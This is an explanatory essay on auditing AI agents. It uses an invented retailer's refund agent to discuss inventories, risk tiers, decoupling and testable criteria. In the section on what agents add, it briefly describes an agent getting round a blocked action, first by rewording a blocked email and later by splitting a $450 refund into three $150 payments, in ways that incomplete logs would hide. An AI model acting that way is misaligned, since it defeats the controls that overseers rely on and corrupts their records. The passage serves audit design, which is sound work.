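# Designing audit and compliance frameworks for AI agents

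## What an audit of AI agents is, and two ways it fails

An audit and compliance framework for AI agents is the set of requirements, controls, records, checks and consequences that an organisation uses to govern the agents it runs. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal that someone gave it. A tool is any function the software can call, such as a database query, an email account or a payment system. A chatbot that explains a shop's returns policy only produces text. If the shop connects the same model to its order database and payment system and gives it the goal of settling complaints, the chatbot becomes an agent, because its output can now trigger payments.

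Companies that hand such work to software want to know whether it follows their rules, and regulators, insurers or customers may want proof. Auditing is the usual way to provide that proof. Accountants developed it for company finances, and governments later extended it to hospitals, schools and public spending. Much of the scholarship on how audits fail is decades older than language models.

### The parts of an audit

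In an audit of an AI agent, someone independent of the people who built and run the agent checks evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to someone who can act on it. The audit starts from a responsible party, the organisation or person who answers for the agent and has the power to change it. That party has requirements, which state what the agent must achieve or avoid, and controls, which are the technical or human measures meant to make the agent meet them. A criterion is a requirement written so that an auditor can decide pass or fail. The evidence may consist of logs, test results, interviews or direct observation.

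An activity that lacks any of these parts is not an audit. Developers who test their own agent are doing quality control, and an engineer who watches a live dashboard is monitoring. Both are useful, and an auditor may rely on their results, but neither gives an outsider much reason to believe what the responsible party says about itself.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that are often confused in everyday use. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. Auditability is the system's property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence and checking it against the policy. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.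 This follows almost from the definitions, since an auditor who arrives afterwards cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

An agent can be auditable without anyone being accountable for what it does, as when a company keeps flawless logs that nobody reads. Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five conditions, but their definition of auditing doesn't specify who does the checking. That gap matters because many problems with audits come from the people who do the checking and the people who commission it.

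### The refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer's agent answers complaints and pays 40,000 refunds a month, 2,000 of them above $200. The retailer has one main rule for these larger refunds: the agent pays no refund above $200 unless a named employee approved that refund, for that amount, before payment. "Named" rules out approval through a shared login. "That refund" rules out a blanket approval for the morning's batch, "for that amount" rules out approving $220 and then paying $520, and "before payment" rules out approving on Friday a refund that was paid on Tuesday.

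In an audit of this rule, the retailer is the responsible party, the rule is the criterion, and the payment and approval records are the evidence. The checker might be an internal auditor from outside the customer-service department or an outside firm. The checker could conclude that, of 2,000 payments above $200 in March, 1,988 had a matching prior approval, 9 had none, and 3 had an approval with no recorded time, so nobody can tell whether it came before the payment. Nian and colleagues treat this last result as a third verdict, "undecidable", alongside compliance and violation.

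Suppose the retailer's policy had instead read: "Refunds shall be subject to appropriate oversight." One retailer could meet this by having an employee study every large refund, another by having a manager glance at the monthly total, and a third by keeping a log that someone might read later. All three could claim to comply. This is an empty requirement, meaning one so general that no observable conduct would clearly breach it. An auditor must then either supply their own standard, which the retailer can dispute, or accept whatever the retailer does.

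The other failure is nominal review, which someone carries out and records but which would not detect or change anything. It can happen even under the strictest wording. Suppose the main rule is in force and one employee handles all 2,000 requests a month, about 95 each working day. If she spent four minutes on each, enough to open the order, read the complaint and look for earlier refunds, the task would take 133 hours, most of a full-time job. If she clicked "approve" without looking, at five seconds a request, it would take under three hours. If the retailer gives her the task on top of her other work, she will probably approve requests without looking.

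A nominal review is hard to catch because its paperwork is perfect. Each of the 2,000 payments has an approval with a name, the right amount and a timestamp earlier than the payment. An auditor who tests the main rule will correctly report no deviations, because the agent cannot pay a large refund until someone clicks to approve it. But that click gives no protection against refunds that customers did not deserve.

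### Why organisations produce both failures

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered an explanation for this that doesn't rely on laziness or bad faith, and much later work builds on it. They proposed that many formal structures exist because the law requires them or because courts, professions and the public expect them. The older view, which goes back to Max Weber, was that organisations have departments, rules and procedures because these coordinate complicated work efficiently, but field research kept finding organisations whose members often broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. On Meyer and Rowan's account, an organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures improve its work. For example, a company needs a No Smoking sign to avoid a charge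 of negligence, regardless of whether anybody enforces it.

The expected structures then conflict with the work, because general rules do not fit particular cases. Close inspection would only record the mismatch, so organisations let their activity diverge from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Its signs, they write, include goals that have become "ambiguous or vacuous" (hospitals undertake to treat patients, not to cure them), which is the empty requirement, and inspection that has become a ceremony, which is the nominal review.

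Their account also explains why nobody intervenes. Inspection violates the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, so it lowers morale, and managers tend to avoid it. If the head of customer service starts checking the approving employee's decisions, he signals that he doubts her. Bringing in an external auditor doesn't solve this by itself, because accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies also often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, which gives them more stability and certainty than inspection would.

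Meyer and Rowan expected the problem to be worst where output is hard to appraise. They observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that a high school graduate is harder to discredit. Refunds fall somewhere between, because anyone can verify the amount and time of an approval, but deciding whether the customer should have had the money takes judgement. One would expect the ceremony to occur mainly in the checks on that judgement.

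Their paper was theoretical, with illustrations and propositions for others to test. In *Explaining institutional decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large US corporations that were under outside pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show control over their managers. Firms responded by formally adopting programmes to buy back their own shares. Some then bought the shares, while others bought few or none.

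Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, linked the problem to the wording of rules. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she examined how US employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination without defining compliance. Employers created visible structures, such as anti-discrimination offices and written procedures, and so shaped what compliance came to mean. On this account, the two failures reinforce each other. A retailer that has to show "appropriate oversight", and can decide what that means, will probably choose something cheap that looks like oversight, such as a column of approvals.

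Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, applied the same suspicion to auditing itself in *The Audit Society* (1997). According to a case study of his research for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, organisations made themselves "auditable" by creating and expanding quantitative performance measures. Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine outcomes and the effectiveness of policy, but tended to examine measurable outputs and cost. For the retailer, a similar measure would be the share of large refunds with a recorded approval, which can stay at 100% for years without anyone measuring how much money is lost to unjustified claims.

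Power saw the growth of special units to manage external audits, such as audit committees and audit officers, as a sign of decoupling. Bromley, Hwang and Powell point out in *Decoupling revisited* (2012) that the audits do take place in such cases, but the units keep them at a distance from the organisation's core goals. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power asked why auditing keeps expanding despite the criticism. Part of his answer is that producing an audit trail shapes the dispositions of the people who produce it.

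Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, the more familiar form, an organisation fails to do what its policy prescribes. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy, but following it does little for the goal. An audit that takes place but achieves little is an example of the second form. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more prevalent and consequential of the two, as organisations face growing pressure to align their practices with their written policies.

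An auditor has to look for the two failures in different places. If the agent pays large refunds without approval, practice departs from policy, and anyone who matches payments to approvals will find out. The employee who clicks through her 2,000 requests complies with the main rule, so the gap is between means and end, and matching records will never reveal it. If the retailer had also required her to open each order before deciding, the same clicking would breach policy, and a log of opened orders would expose it. Much of the skill in drafting requirements lies in turning gaps between means and end into breaches that records can reveal. But an employee can open an order without reading it, so somebody still has to measure whether bad refunds get through. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling (2024)* similarly argues that researchers on corporate social responsibility need to move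 from studying whether companies carry out such activities to studying what the activities do for the environment and society.

Where nobody does that, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complex, reform to become perpetual, and resources to shift away from core goals. For example, a retailer might respond to one embarrassing refund by requiring a second approver, to the next by adding a weekly report on approvals, and to a third by forming a committee to read the report.

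A serious reply to this pessimism is that formal structures can change practice over time. Meyer and Rowan held that people who display commitment to a structure often also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Later researchers have documented "recoupling", in which separated policies and practices come together again. A gap between policy and practice also doesn't prove bad intent. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firmwide coordination, the response could be deliberate or emerge without a plan. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly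 chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice.

This gives the retailer a good reason to keep a weak approval step, because it can improve the step by putting the customer's refund history on the approval screen or sending the employee fewer cases. An auditor still has little reason to pass the step on that basis today. Recoupling happens, but these studies do not report how often ceremonies become working controls, and all of them concern people and institutions that change slowly.

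### What agents add

Agents inherit these problems from the organisations that run them and add others. The most obvious is that agents take actions, which Nian and colleagues say already include deleting files, sending messages, issuing payments and invoking third-party components. When the refund agent errs, the money may be gone before anyone reads the log. A later audit can establish what happened and who was responsible, but it cannot recover the money, so the auditor also has to examine the controls that operate before payment.

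Agents also work through long chains of steps, and the log may omit important ones. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent changed the content and obtained a human's approval on the second attempt. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around a block. Similarly, if a control stops the refund agent from paying a customer $450, the agent might pay $150 three times, and each payment on its own would comply with the main rule. Delegation makes the chain even harder to follow. When one agent passes a task to another, which calls a third-party component, which calls an outside service, the log may show only the last agent's call and not who started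 the task.

The same input can also produce different behaviour. Language models usually generate text by drawing each next fragment at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the agent may handle a complaint correctly today and mishandle the same complaint tomorrow. One correct run is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than it often is with conventional software. Suppose the agent bypasses approval in 0.5% of large refunds, or ten a month. An auditor who tries 20 large refunds has about a 90% chance of seeing no bypass.

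Finally, agents change often. The retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, connects a new tool or raises a limit, and the company that supplies the model replaces it with a newer version. A financial auditor examines a year that is over, but an auditor who tested the refund agent in March may be reporting in April on software that is no longer in use, even though the rule, the employee and the approval screen have not changed. The audit's conclusion therefore has to name the model, instructions and tools it applies to.

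## Deciding what the audit covers

An auditor of the refund agent first has to decide what counts as "the agent". Customers deal with a deployed system: the language model, the instructions the retailer wrote for it, the tools it can call, the memory it keeps between conversations, the permissions on its accounts, and the employees who approve its larger payments. The model can't pay anyone without the rest of this system. Two retailers could run the same model with the same instruction to seek approval for refunds above $200, while only one has a payment system that rejects larger refunds without approval. The model's developer tests it and may publish the results, but no test of the model will reveal that the other retailer relies on the instruction alone.

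Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines a partial or simplified unit, such as a single component, and treats the result as enough to judge the overall risk. They write about the companies that build the most capable models, but the four forms they describe also apply to a retailer. In portfolio blindness, the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. In configuration drift, the auditor tests a set-up that differs from the one in use, perhaps because someone has since connected a new tool. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, as when the refund agent respects the limit in every conversation but a customer gets more than the limit by opening three. The last form is a boundary mismatch, in which a company guards its public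 product well but leaves the systems behind it exposed. A retailer might, for example, defend its chat window well but let any employee edit the approval database.

Judging a system by its model alone can also make the system look worse than it is, since strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low. Tests of the model are still useful evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 agents it examined rely on just three families of models, so one careful evaluation of a model can inform the audits of many agents.

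### Finding the agents

An organisation needs an inventory of its agents before it can choose which systems to audit, and many organisations don't have a good one. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It found that 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both figures refer to all respondents, at least half were confident and had also discovered unknown agents. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation and scripting, and 40% of respondents named purchased software with built-in automation. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, so the figures may be too high. Discovering unknown agents also depends partly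 on looking for them. In a separate survey commissioned by the vendor Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents.

An auditor who only checks that the agents listed in the inventory exist will never find one that the inventory omits. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, illustrates this with sales records. Tracing ledger entries back to customer orders shows whether the recorded sales were genuine. To find omitted sales, the auditor has to start from the orders and look for each one in the ledger. Under the US standard on audit evidence, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors who use information from the company are expected to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over its accuracy and completeness.

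An audit of agents should start from a source that the people who keep the inventory do not control, such as the credentials the IT department has issued or the bills from model suppliers. Suppose the retailer's inventory lists 12 agents, but the bill from its model supplier shows charges against 15 access keys. Twelve of the keys match the inventory. Two belong to abandoned experiments but still work. The last belongs to an agent that the finance team built to credit customers' accounts after failed deliveries, and nobody outside that team knew it could issue credits.

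Each source misses some agents. A list of credentials would reveal every agent if each had its own, but Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that only 36% of surveyed organisations give agents a dedicated identity, while 43% use shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Many organisations do several of these at once. In a list of credentials, an agent that uses an employee's login can't be distinguished from the employee. Billing records would show that agent, but not one that came inside purchased software and runs on the vendor's account with the model supplier. An auditor therefore needs at least two sources. For the retailer, a good third would be the payment system's own list of accounts that can issue refunds or credits, whether people or software use them.

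Public bodies have kept AI inventories for longer than most companies, but these inventories have often been incomplete or inaccurate. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 federal agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, though some of these faults were blank fields rather than missing systems. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, although the law required it to. In the Netherlands, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used, but only 5% were in the public register, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, which summarises the findings, notes that organisations do not have to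 register every system, so that figure overstates non-compliance.

### Recording configurations, owners and suppliers

Because agents change so often, each inventory entry needs to record the agent's configuration: its model and version, the text of its instructions, its tools and their permissions, its memory sources, its current limits, and who can give approvals.

Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, adapts a method from software engineering for this purpose. Every item in the configuration is stored as a series of fixed revisions, so changing even one word of the instructions creates a new revision and leaves the old one intact. A "release baseline" is a fixed list of specific revisions that together define the whole system, and what the agent does at run time is linked to the revisions it ran on. If the retailer changed the instructions on 18 March, an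 auditor who samples March's 2,000 large refunds would be testing payments made under two configurations. Baselines let the auditor sort the payments by configuration and test each group, which reduces the risk of blaming the current instructions for a fault in the old ones. Quessadda-Vial tested the scheme on configurations from three common toolkits for building agents. The results support the claim that one format can represent all three, but they leave open whether auditors find more faults with it. Baselines also miss changes the retailer cannot see, such as when the model supplier adjusts a filter without changing the version name.

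The record should also name an owner who can change the agent or switch it off. Help Net Security reports that organisations split responsibility for agents' access among security, development, engineering and IT teams, and that some could not identify any owner. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a central system issue and track all agent identities, and that each identity be tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If it is tied to a supervising agent or a department, the record should also name the person responsible for that agent or department, so that the auditor knows who can answer for a fault.

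Agents call other agents and outside services, so the auditor has to follow those links and decide where to stop. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent whether a parcel arrived. The courier's agent has no access to the retailer's money, but if it wrongly reports the parcel as lost, the refund agent pays. The auditor can sensibly stop at a component that can neither trigger a payment nor supply a fact that a payment depends on. IMDA recommends a similar exercise from computer security, taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. An organisation can also shorten the chain by restricting what its agents can access. In a case study that IMDA published, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines the agents that come with purchased software to that software's own data and functions.

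For systems that come from outside the organisation, the auditor depends on what suppliers disclose. Staufer and colleagues give the best measure so far of how much they disclose. They screened 95 candidates and selected 30 agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025, could take on general-purpose tasks, and either had substantial public interest or came from a large developer. For each agent they filled in 45 fields from public documents and correspondence, without testing the agent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents.

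Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across the 30 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card, a developer's report on testing and risks, that covered the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A retailer would most likely buy a platform for building its own agents. These platforms had the largest share of blank safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

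These numbers measure what developers disclose, and a developer may test thoroughly but publish nothing. A large customer can ask for results under contract, but a retailer that hasn't asked will often have nothing to show its auditor about the part of the system it bought. HubSpot's Breeze Agents illustrate how this can leave neither the platform nor its customer clearly responsible. Staufer and colleagues write that the platform cannot foresee every use customers make of it, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The auditor should record such a part as unexamined, because omitting it would suggest that someone had checked it.

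### Sorting agents by risk

An auditor with many agents to cover has to examine some more closely than others. IMDA's guidance distinguishes two properties that people often conflate when they call an agent "powerful". Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to act towards its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, a programming agent that can read any file on its own initiative but change none has a small action-space and high autonomy. If it could change files and browse the web, but a person had to approve each step, it would have a large action-space and low autonomy.

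According to the guidance, a wider scope of action makes an error more severe, and more autonomy makes an error more likely. Severity also depends on reversibility, meaning whether someone can easily undo what the agent did. The retailer could use these three properties to define three tiers. An agent belongs in the low tier if it can only read data or make changes that an employee can easily undo. It belongs in the middle tier if it can take actions that are hard to undo, but each one requires a person's approval or is constrained by a fixed limit. It belongs in the high tier if it can take any such action without either constraint.

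| Agent | Action-space | Autonomy | Reversibility | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint summariser | Reads complaints and writes a weekly internal summary | High: chooses what to read and report | An employee can correct the summary | Low |
| Refund agent | Reads orders and pays customers | Medium: decides alone up to $200, needs approval above | The retailer can rarely recover a payment | Middle |
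| Purchasing agent | Browses suppliers' websites and places orders of any size | High: chooses supplier, quantity and timing | Orders commit the retailer by contract | High |

The summariser has more autonomy than the refund agent but sits a tier lower, because the worst it can do is mislead a manager until somebody notices. The refund agent stays in the middle tier only while the $200 limit holds, so the auditor should base the tier on what the agent's payment account permits, regardless of the agent's instructions. If the account permits a $5,000 payment without approval, the agent belongs in the high tier.

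Assigning tiers by the risk of each individual action also ignores volume. If the 38,000 smaller refunds average $40 and the 2,000 larger ones average $350, the smaller refunds total about $1.5 million a month and the larger ones $700,000. Most of the money would then be refunded without anyone's approval, because each small refund looks low-risk on its own.

Some companies assign tiers to actions instead of agents. Dayos, a company that automates office work, told IMDA that it scored each type of request to its IT help desk on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include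 security changes. The retailer could use the same method to put large and small refunds in different tiers. This account comes from Dayos itself and includes no error rates.

Whoever assigns the risk tiers has a reason to set them low. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that government organisations classified most of their AI systems as "minimal risk", and warned that they have an incentive to do so because it spares them further requirements. An auditor can counter this by drawing a random sample of agents from the low tier and independently working out each one's tier from its permissions.

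### One system or the whole organisation

Suppose the retailer commissions an audit of the refund agent alone. The auditor tests it thoroughly and finds no deviations, and the retailer shows the certificate to its insurer. But the audit didn't cover the finance team's agent, which credits customers' accounts without any approval. The certificate is accurate, but it gives the insurer a false picture of how the retailer's agents give away money. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same problem at AI developers, where an audit of the main public product would miss internal tools that may have broader permissions.

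A certificate for the right product can also leave out what the buyer needs to know. HubSpot holds several compliance certifications for Breeze, including SOC 2, which concerns a service company's controls over data. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform also underwent penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in, but they found no published method or results. A retailer could not learn from either kind of check whether an agent built on the platform pays the right refunds. Of the 30 agents in their sample, 25 had no published safety results, while only 5 had no documented compliance standard.

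Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as a whole as the most important level of analysis. Their case is strongest when the company chooses the scope, since it will tend to offer its best-behaved system. But their argument is based on AI developers, where a single model theft could undo the safeguards on every product. By contrast, a retailer's complaint summariser and purchasing agent may have little in common except that the same company uses them.

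Auditing everything in depth is also slow. In their scheme, a limited audit of one system takes weeks, while an audit that lets the auditor examine any area of concern takes years and is not yet feasible. An audit of the whole organisation may also drift towards requirements that are too vague to test, such as whether the retailer "manages AI risk appropriately". The rule about refunds above $200 is testable because it concerns one system.

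The two scopes suit different questions, and a framework can use both. At the organisation level, the auditor checks that the inventory is complete, every agent has an owner and the tiers are right. This work is fairly cheap, and in the example it would have exposed the finance team's agent. The auditor then examines in depth every high-tier system, most middle-tier systems and a random few low-tier ones. Brundage and colleagues leave room for these narrower audits, provided that the auditor states each conclusion in relation to the company as a whole. The retailer's certificate for the refund agent would therefore have to state that two other, unaudited agents can also pay or credit customers.

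## Writing requirements that can be tested

An auditor who has chosen the refund agent for close examination needs requirements to test it against. The auditor can use records to check whether a named employee approved each refund above $200 before payment, but not whether oversight was "appropriate". Making requirements more precise also has drawbacks, as legal scholars have found in decades of debate over matters from bank charters to tax codes.

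### Precise rules and open standards

In this debate, a rule settles in advance what people may do, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to decide afterwards whether the conduct was acceptable. Kaplow (1992) compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to write, because the lawmaker has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act, and a judge has to do so again later.

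The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the retailer's managers would need 60 hours to agree on a list of grounds that justify a large refund. Without the list, the approving employee spends an extra three minutes on each case deciding what would be fair. At 2,000 cases a month, the list would save 100 hours a month and make up for the time spent agreeing on it in under three weeks. At ten cases a month, that would take ten years, and the retailer would do better to rely on the employee's judgement.

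Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to conform to a command when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do. The difference between a precise command and a vague one is sharper for software. A payment system can compare an amount with $200 before it pays, but it has no simple way to check whether a refund is fair.

He distinguished the timing of a command from its complexity. A rule can contain twenty conditions, while a judge applying a standard may look at only one fact. So when people complain that rules treat different cases alike, they are often complaining about simple rules, and a more detailed rule may fix the problem.

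But detail can make a rule hard to apply. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three versions of a retirement rule for airline pilots. The simplest bars anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after turning 60. An open version bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. A detailed version bars anyone whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements match certain combinations in tables. Diver judges them on transparency (whether the words have a well-defined meaning that their audience accepts), accessibility (whether people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (whether they produce the results the policymaker wanted). The age limit is transparent and accessible but grounds many safe pilots. The open version seems to match the policymaker's aim, but people interpret it in widely varying ways. The tables may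 be objective and even accurate, but they are hard to apply.

Compromises tend to have the same problems. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 is vague, and an exception for those who can run five miles in 40 minutes tests the wrong thing. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable, such as age, alertness and skill, adds little unless the list also defines and weights them. A retailer would likewise gain little by defining appropriate oversight as "oversight that takes account of the amount, the customer's history and the complexity of the case".

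Diver proposed comparing the total social cost of each version of a rule, including the costs of writing it, applying it, evading it and getting cases wrong. This comparison favours flexible or intricate wording where a wrong classification does great harm, and simple rules where officials have to decide many cases. Of four US agencies whose penalties he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. Diver did part of his research for ACUS, the US body that advises federal agencies on procedure. ACUS has generally favoured precise rules, but Diver concluded that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule.

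His analysis also helps to explain why organisations write empty requirements even when nobody means to mislead. The more people have to agree on a text, and the more their values differ, the harder it is to negotiate precise wording, so committees are likely to favour vague wording. If the finance department wants a person to review every refund and customer service wants no customer to wait, both can sign a policy that calls for "appropriate oversight", but whoever applies the policy then has to settle their disagreement.

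Open wording can also be a sensible choice, because nobody can foresee every way of causing harm. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) gives an example from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. Five traders at Citigroup's London office developed a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and they then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because no rule-maker had imagined the strategy. The FSA still fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit, under two general principles about taking due care and managing risk. Rule-writers have even more to foresee when an AI agent can combine its tools in unexpected ways.

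Principles also have weaknesses. Black argues that a principle is only as certain as the shared understanding of it between regulators and firms. If the regulator punishes every misjudgement, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and if they are unsure what the regulator will accept, they may become overcautious. The financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, but Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, notes that detailed rules did not fare much better.

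Black also argues that, past a certain point, adding detail to rules makes people less sure what applies to them, because it creates more gaps and contradictions. She recommends a tiered structure, in which detailed rules support general principles where needed and the principles cover gaps between the rules. The retailer could put a general duty at the top, such as "the agent pays only refunds that customers are owed, and a person decides the large ones", and testable rules beneath it. The auditor would count deviations from the rules and use the duty to judge whether the rules still serve their purpose.

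### Prescribing means, results or management

The writer of a requirement also has to choose which stage of the work it should govern. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three approaches. Technology-based regulation prescribes the means, for example by requiring the payment system to reject any large refund without an approval. Performance-based regulation prescribes a result, such as a maximum share of refund money going to unjustified claims. Management-based regulation requires the organisation to plan. It must work out how its agents could cause harm, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong.

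Rules that prescribe methods work well where organisations operate alike and their technology is stable, because one method suits most of them. Rules that prescribe results work well where the regulator can measure those results cheaply. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where organisations differ and results are hard to measure.

A regulator of AI agents in general usually has difficulty both prescribing specific behavior and measuring results. A refund agent and a programming agent have little in common, both may change next month, and some of the harm they do is hard to count. The retailer's managers have only one payment system, so they can prescribe how it must behave, and they can measure unjustified refunds by re-examining a sample. Even if a law imposes only a broad duty to manage risk, the retailer can and should write narrower requirements for itself.

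Management requirements can still be specific enough to inspect. In the United States, a system called HACCP requires meat and poultry processors to identify each point in production at which they can control a hazard. For each point, they must set a limit, decide how often to check that it is met, and plan what to do when it isn't. The firm chooses the limits, but an inspector can check whether the plan contains each of these elements and whether the firm follows it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents requires operating instructions on eight listed matters, including initial startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. A similar list for the refund agent might include changing the model, responding to a failure of the approval system and switching the agent off in an emergency.

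Massachusetts took a looser approach to toxic chemicals. Its regulations require firms that use large quantities to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of using less. Coglianese and Lazer warn that under such wording neither the firm nor the inspector may know what an "appropriate" procedure is, and that some inspectors may exploit the ambiguity to the firm's advantage. Still, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, although the law required them only to plan. That figure is self-reported and may include facilities that carried out only a few of their projects. Firms can also save money by using fewer chemicals, so the result mainly supports loose requirements where the organisation would gain from meeting them. A retailer gains from preventing overpayments, but has less reason to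 find customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

A requirement to fix problems can even discourage an organisation from looking for them. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that a review will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, so the review is worth up to $100,000. If the regulator can force the firm to act on whatever it finds, and the firm also sees a 10% chance of finding something that would cost it $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, even before the cost of the review. The firm will then avoid looking if it can. A policy that obliges the retailer to fix every weakness it discovers in its agents should therefore also oblige it to search, state where it must search, and give the auditor access to the underlying data.

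None of this helps if the inspector cannot judge the plan. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 GAO report that found the government's meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate HACCP plans.

### What makes a criterion suitable

Auditors have their own test of whether a requirement is fit to audit against. The international standard ISAE 3000 governs assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting such work, an auditor has to establish that the criteria are suitable, which means that they have five characteristics:

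- Relevance: the criteria lead to information that helps its intended readers make decisions.
- Completeness: they do not omit factors that would be likely to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they are free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended readers can understand the resulting information.

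Suppose an insurer will read the audit of the refund agent, and one requirement is "Refunds shall be subject to appropriate oversight." This concerns something the insurer cares about, but it fails on reliability because each auditor would have to supply their own standard. It also fails on neutrality if the retailer defines "appropriate" afterwards, since the retailer will tend to choose a meaning it already satisfies. The conclusion "oversight was appropriate" fails on understandability because the insurer may take it to mean that someone studied each large refund.

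The main rule about prior approval is much more reliable but incomplete on its own, because an employee who approves 95 requests a day without reading them still satisfies it. The insurer would certainly want to know about that, so replacing vague words with numbers is not enough.

### Converting "appropriate human oversight"

A good way to start the conversion is to ask what could go wrong without the oversight. For large refunds, the agent could pay a refund without a person deciding to, or a person could decide badly, by approving invalid claims or refusing valid ones. Preventing each of these failures is a separate objective that needs its own criterion, control, test and evidence.

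| Step | A person decides before payment | The person decides well |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No large refund leaves the company without a person's decision | Customers get the large refunds they are owed, and no others |
| Criterion | For every refund above $200, a named employee approved that refund, for that amount, before payment | In 400 decisions drawn at random each quarter, including refusals, a second employee finds at most three wrong under the written grounds |
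| Control | The payment system rejects any refund above $200 that has no matching approval | The approval screen shows the order, the complaint and earlier refunds, and the retailer caps each employee's daily cases |
| Test | Match every large payment to an approval, and attempt an unapproved payment in a test copy of the system | Check that the sample was random, and decide some of the cases again independently |
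| Required evidence | Payment and approval records with names, amounts and times, and a log of rejected payments | The case file as the first employee saw it, and both employees' decisions with reasons |

The criterion about prior approval is a structural rule, because software can check it from recorded fields such as an amount and a time. The criterion about sound decisions is a judgement rule, because someone has to interpret it in each case. Written grounds leave less to interpret. The retailer might accept four grounds: the parcel never arrived, the item was faulty, the customer returned it, or the retailer charged the wrong amount. It could also name the proof for each ground, such as the courier's tracking record or a scan from the warehouse. Employees still have to judge some things, such as whether a photograph shows a fault, but they no longer disagree about what oversight means.

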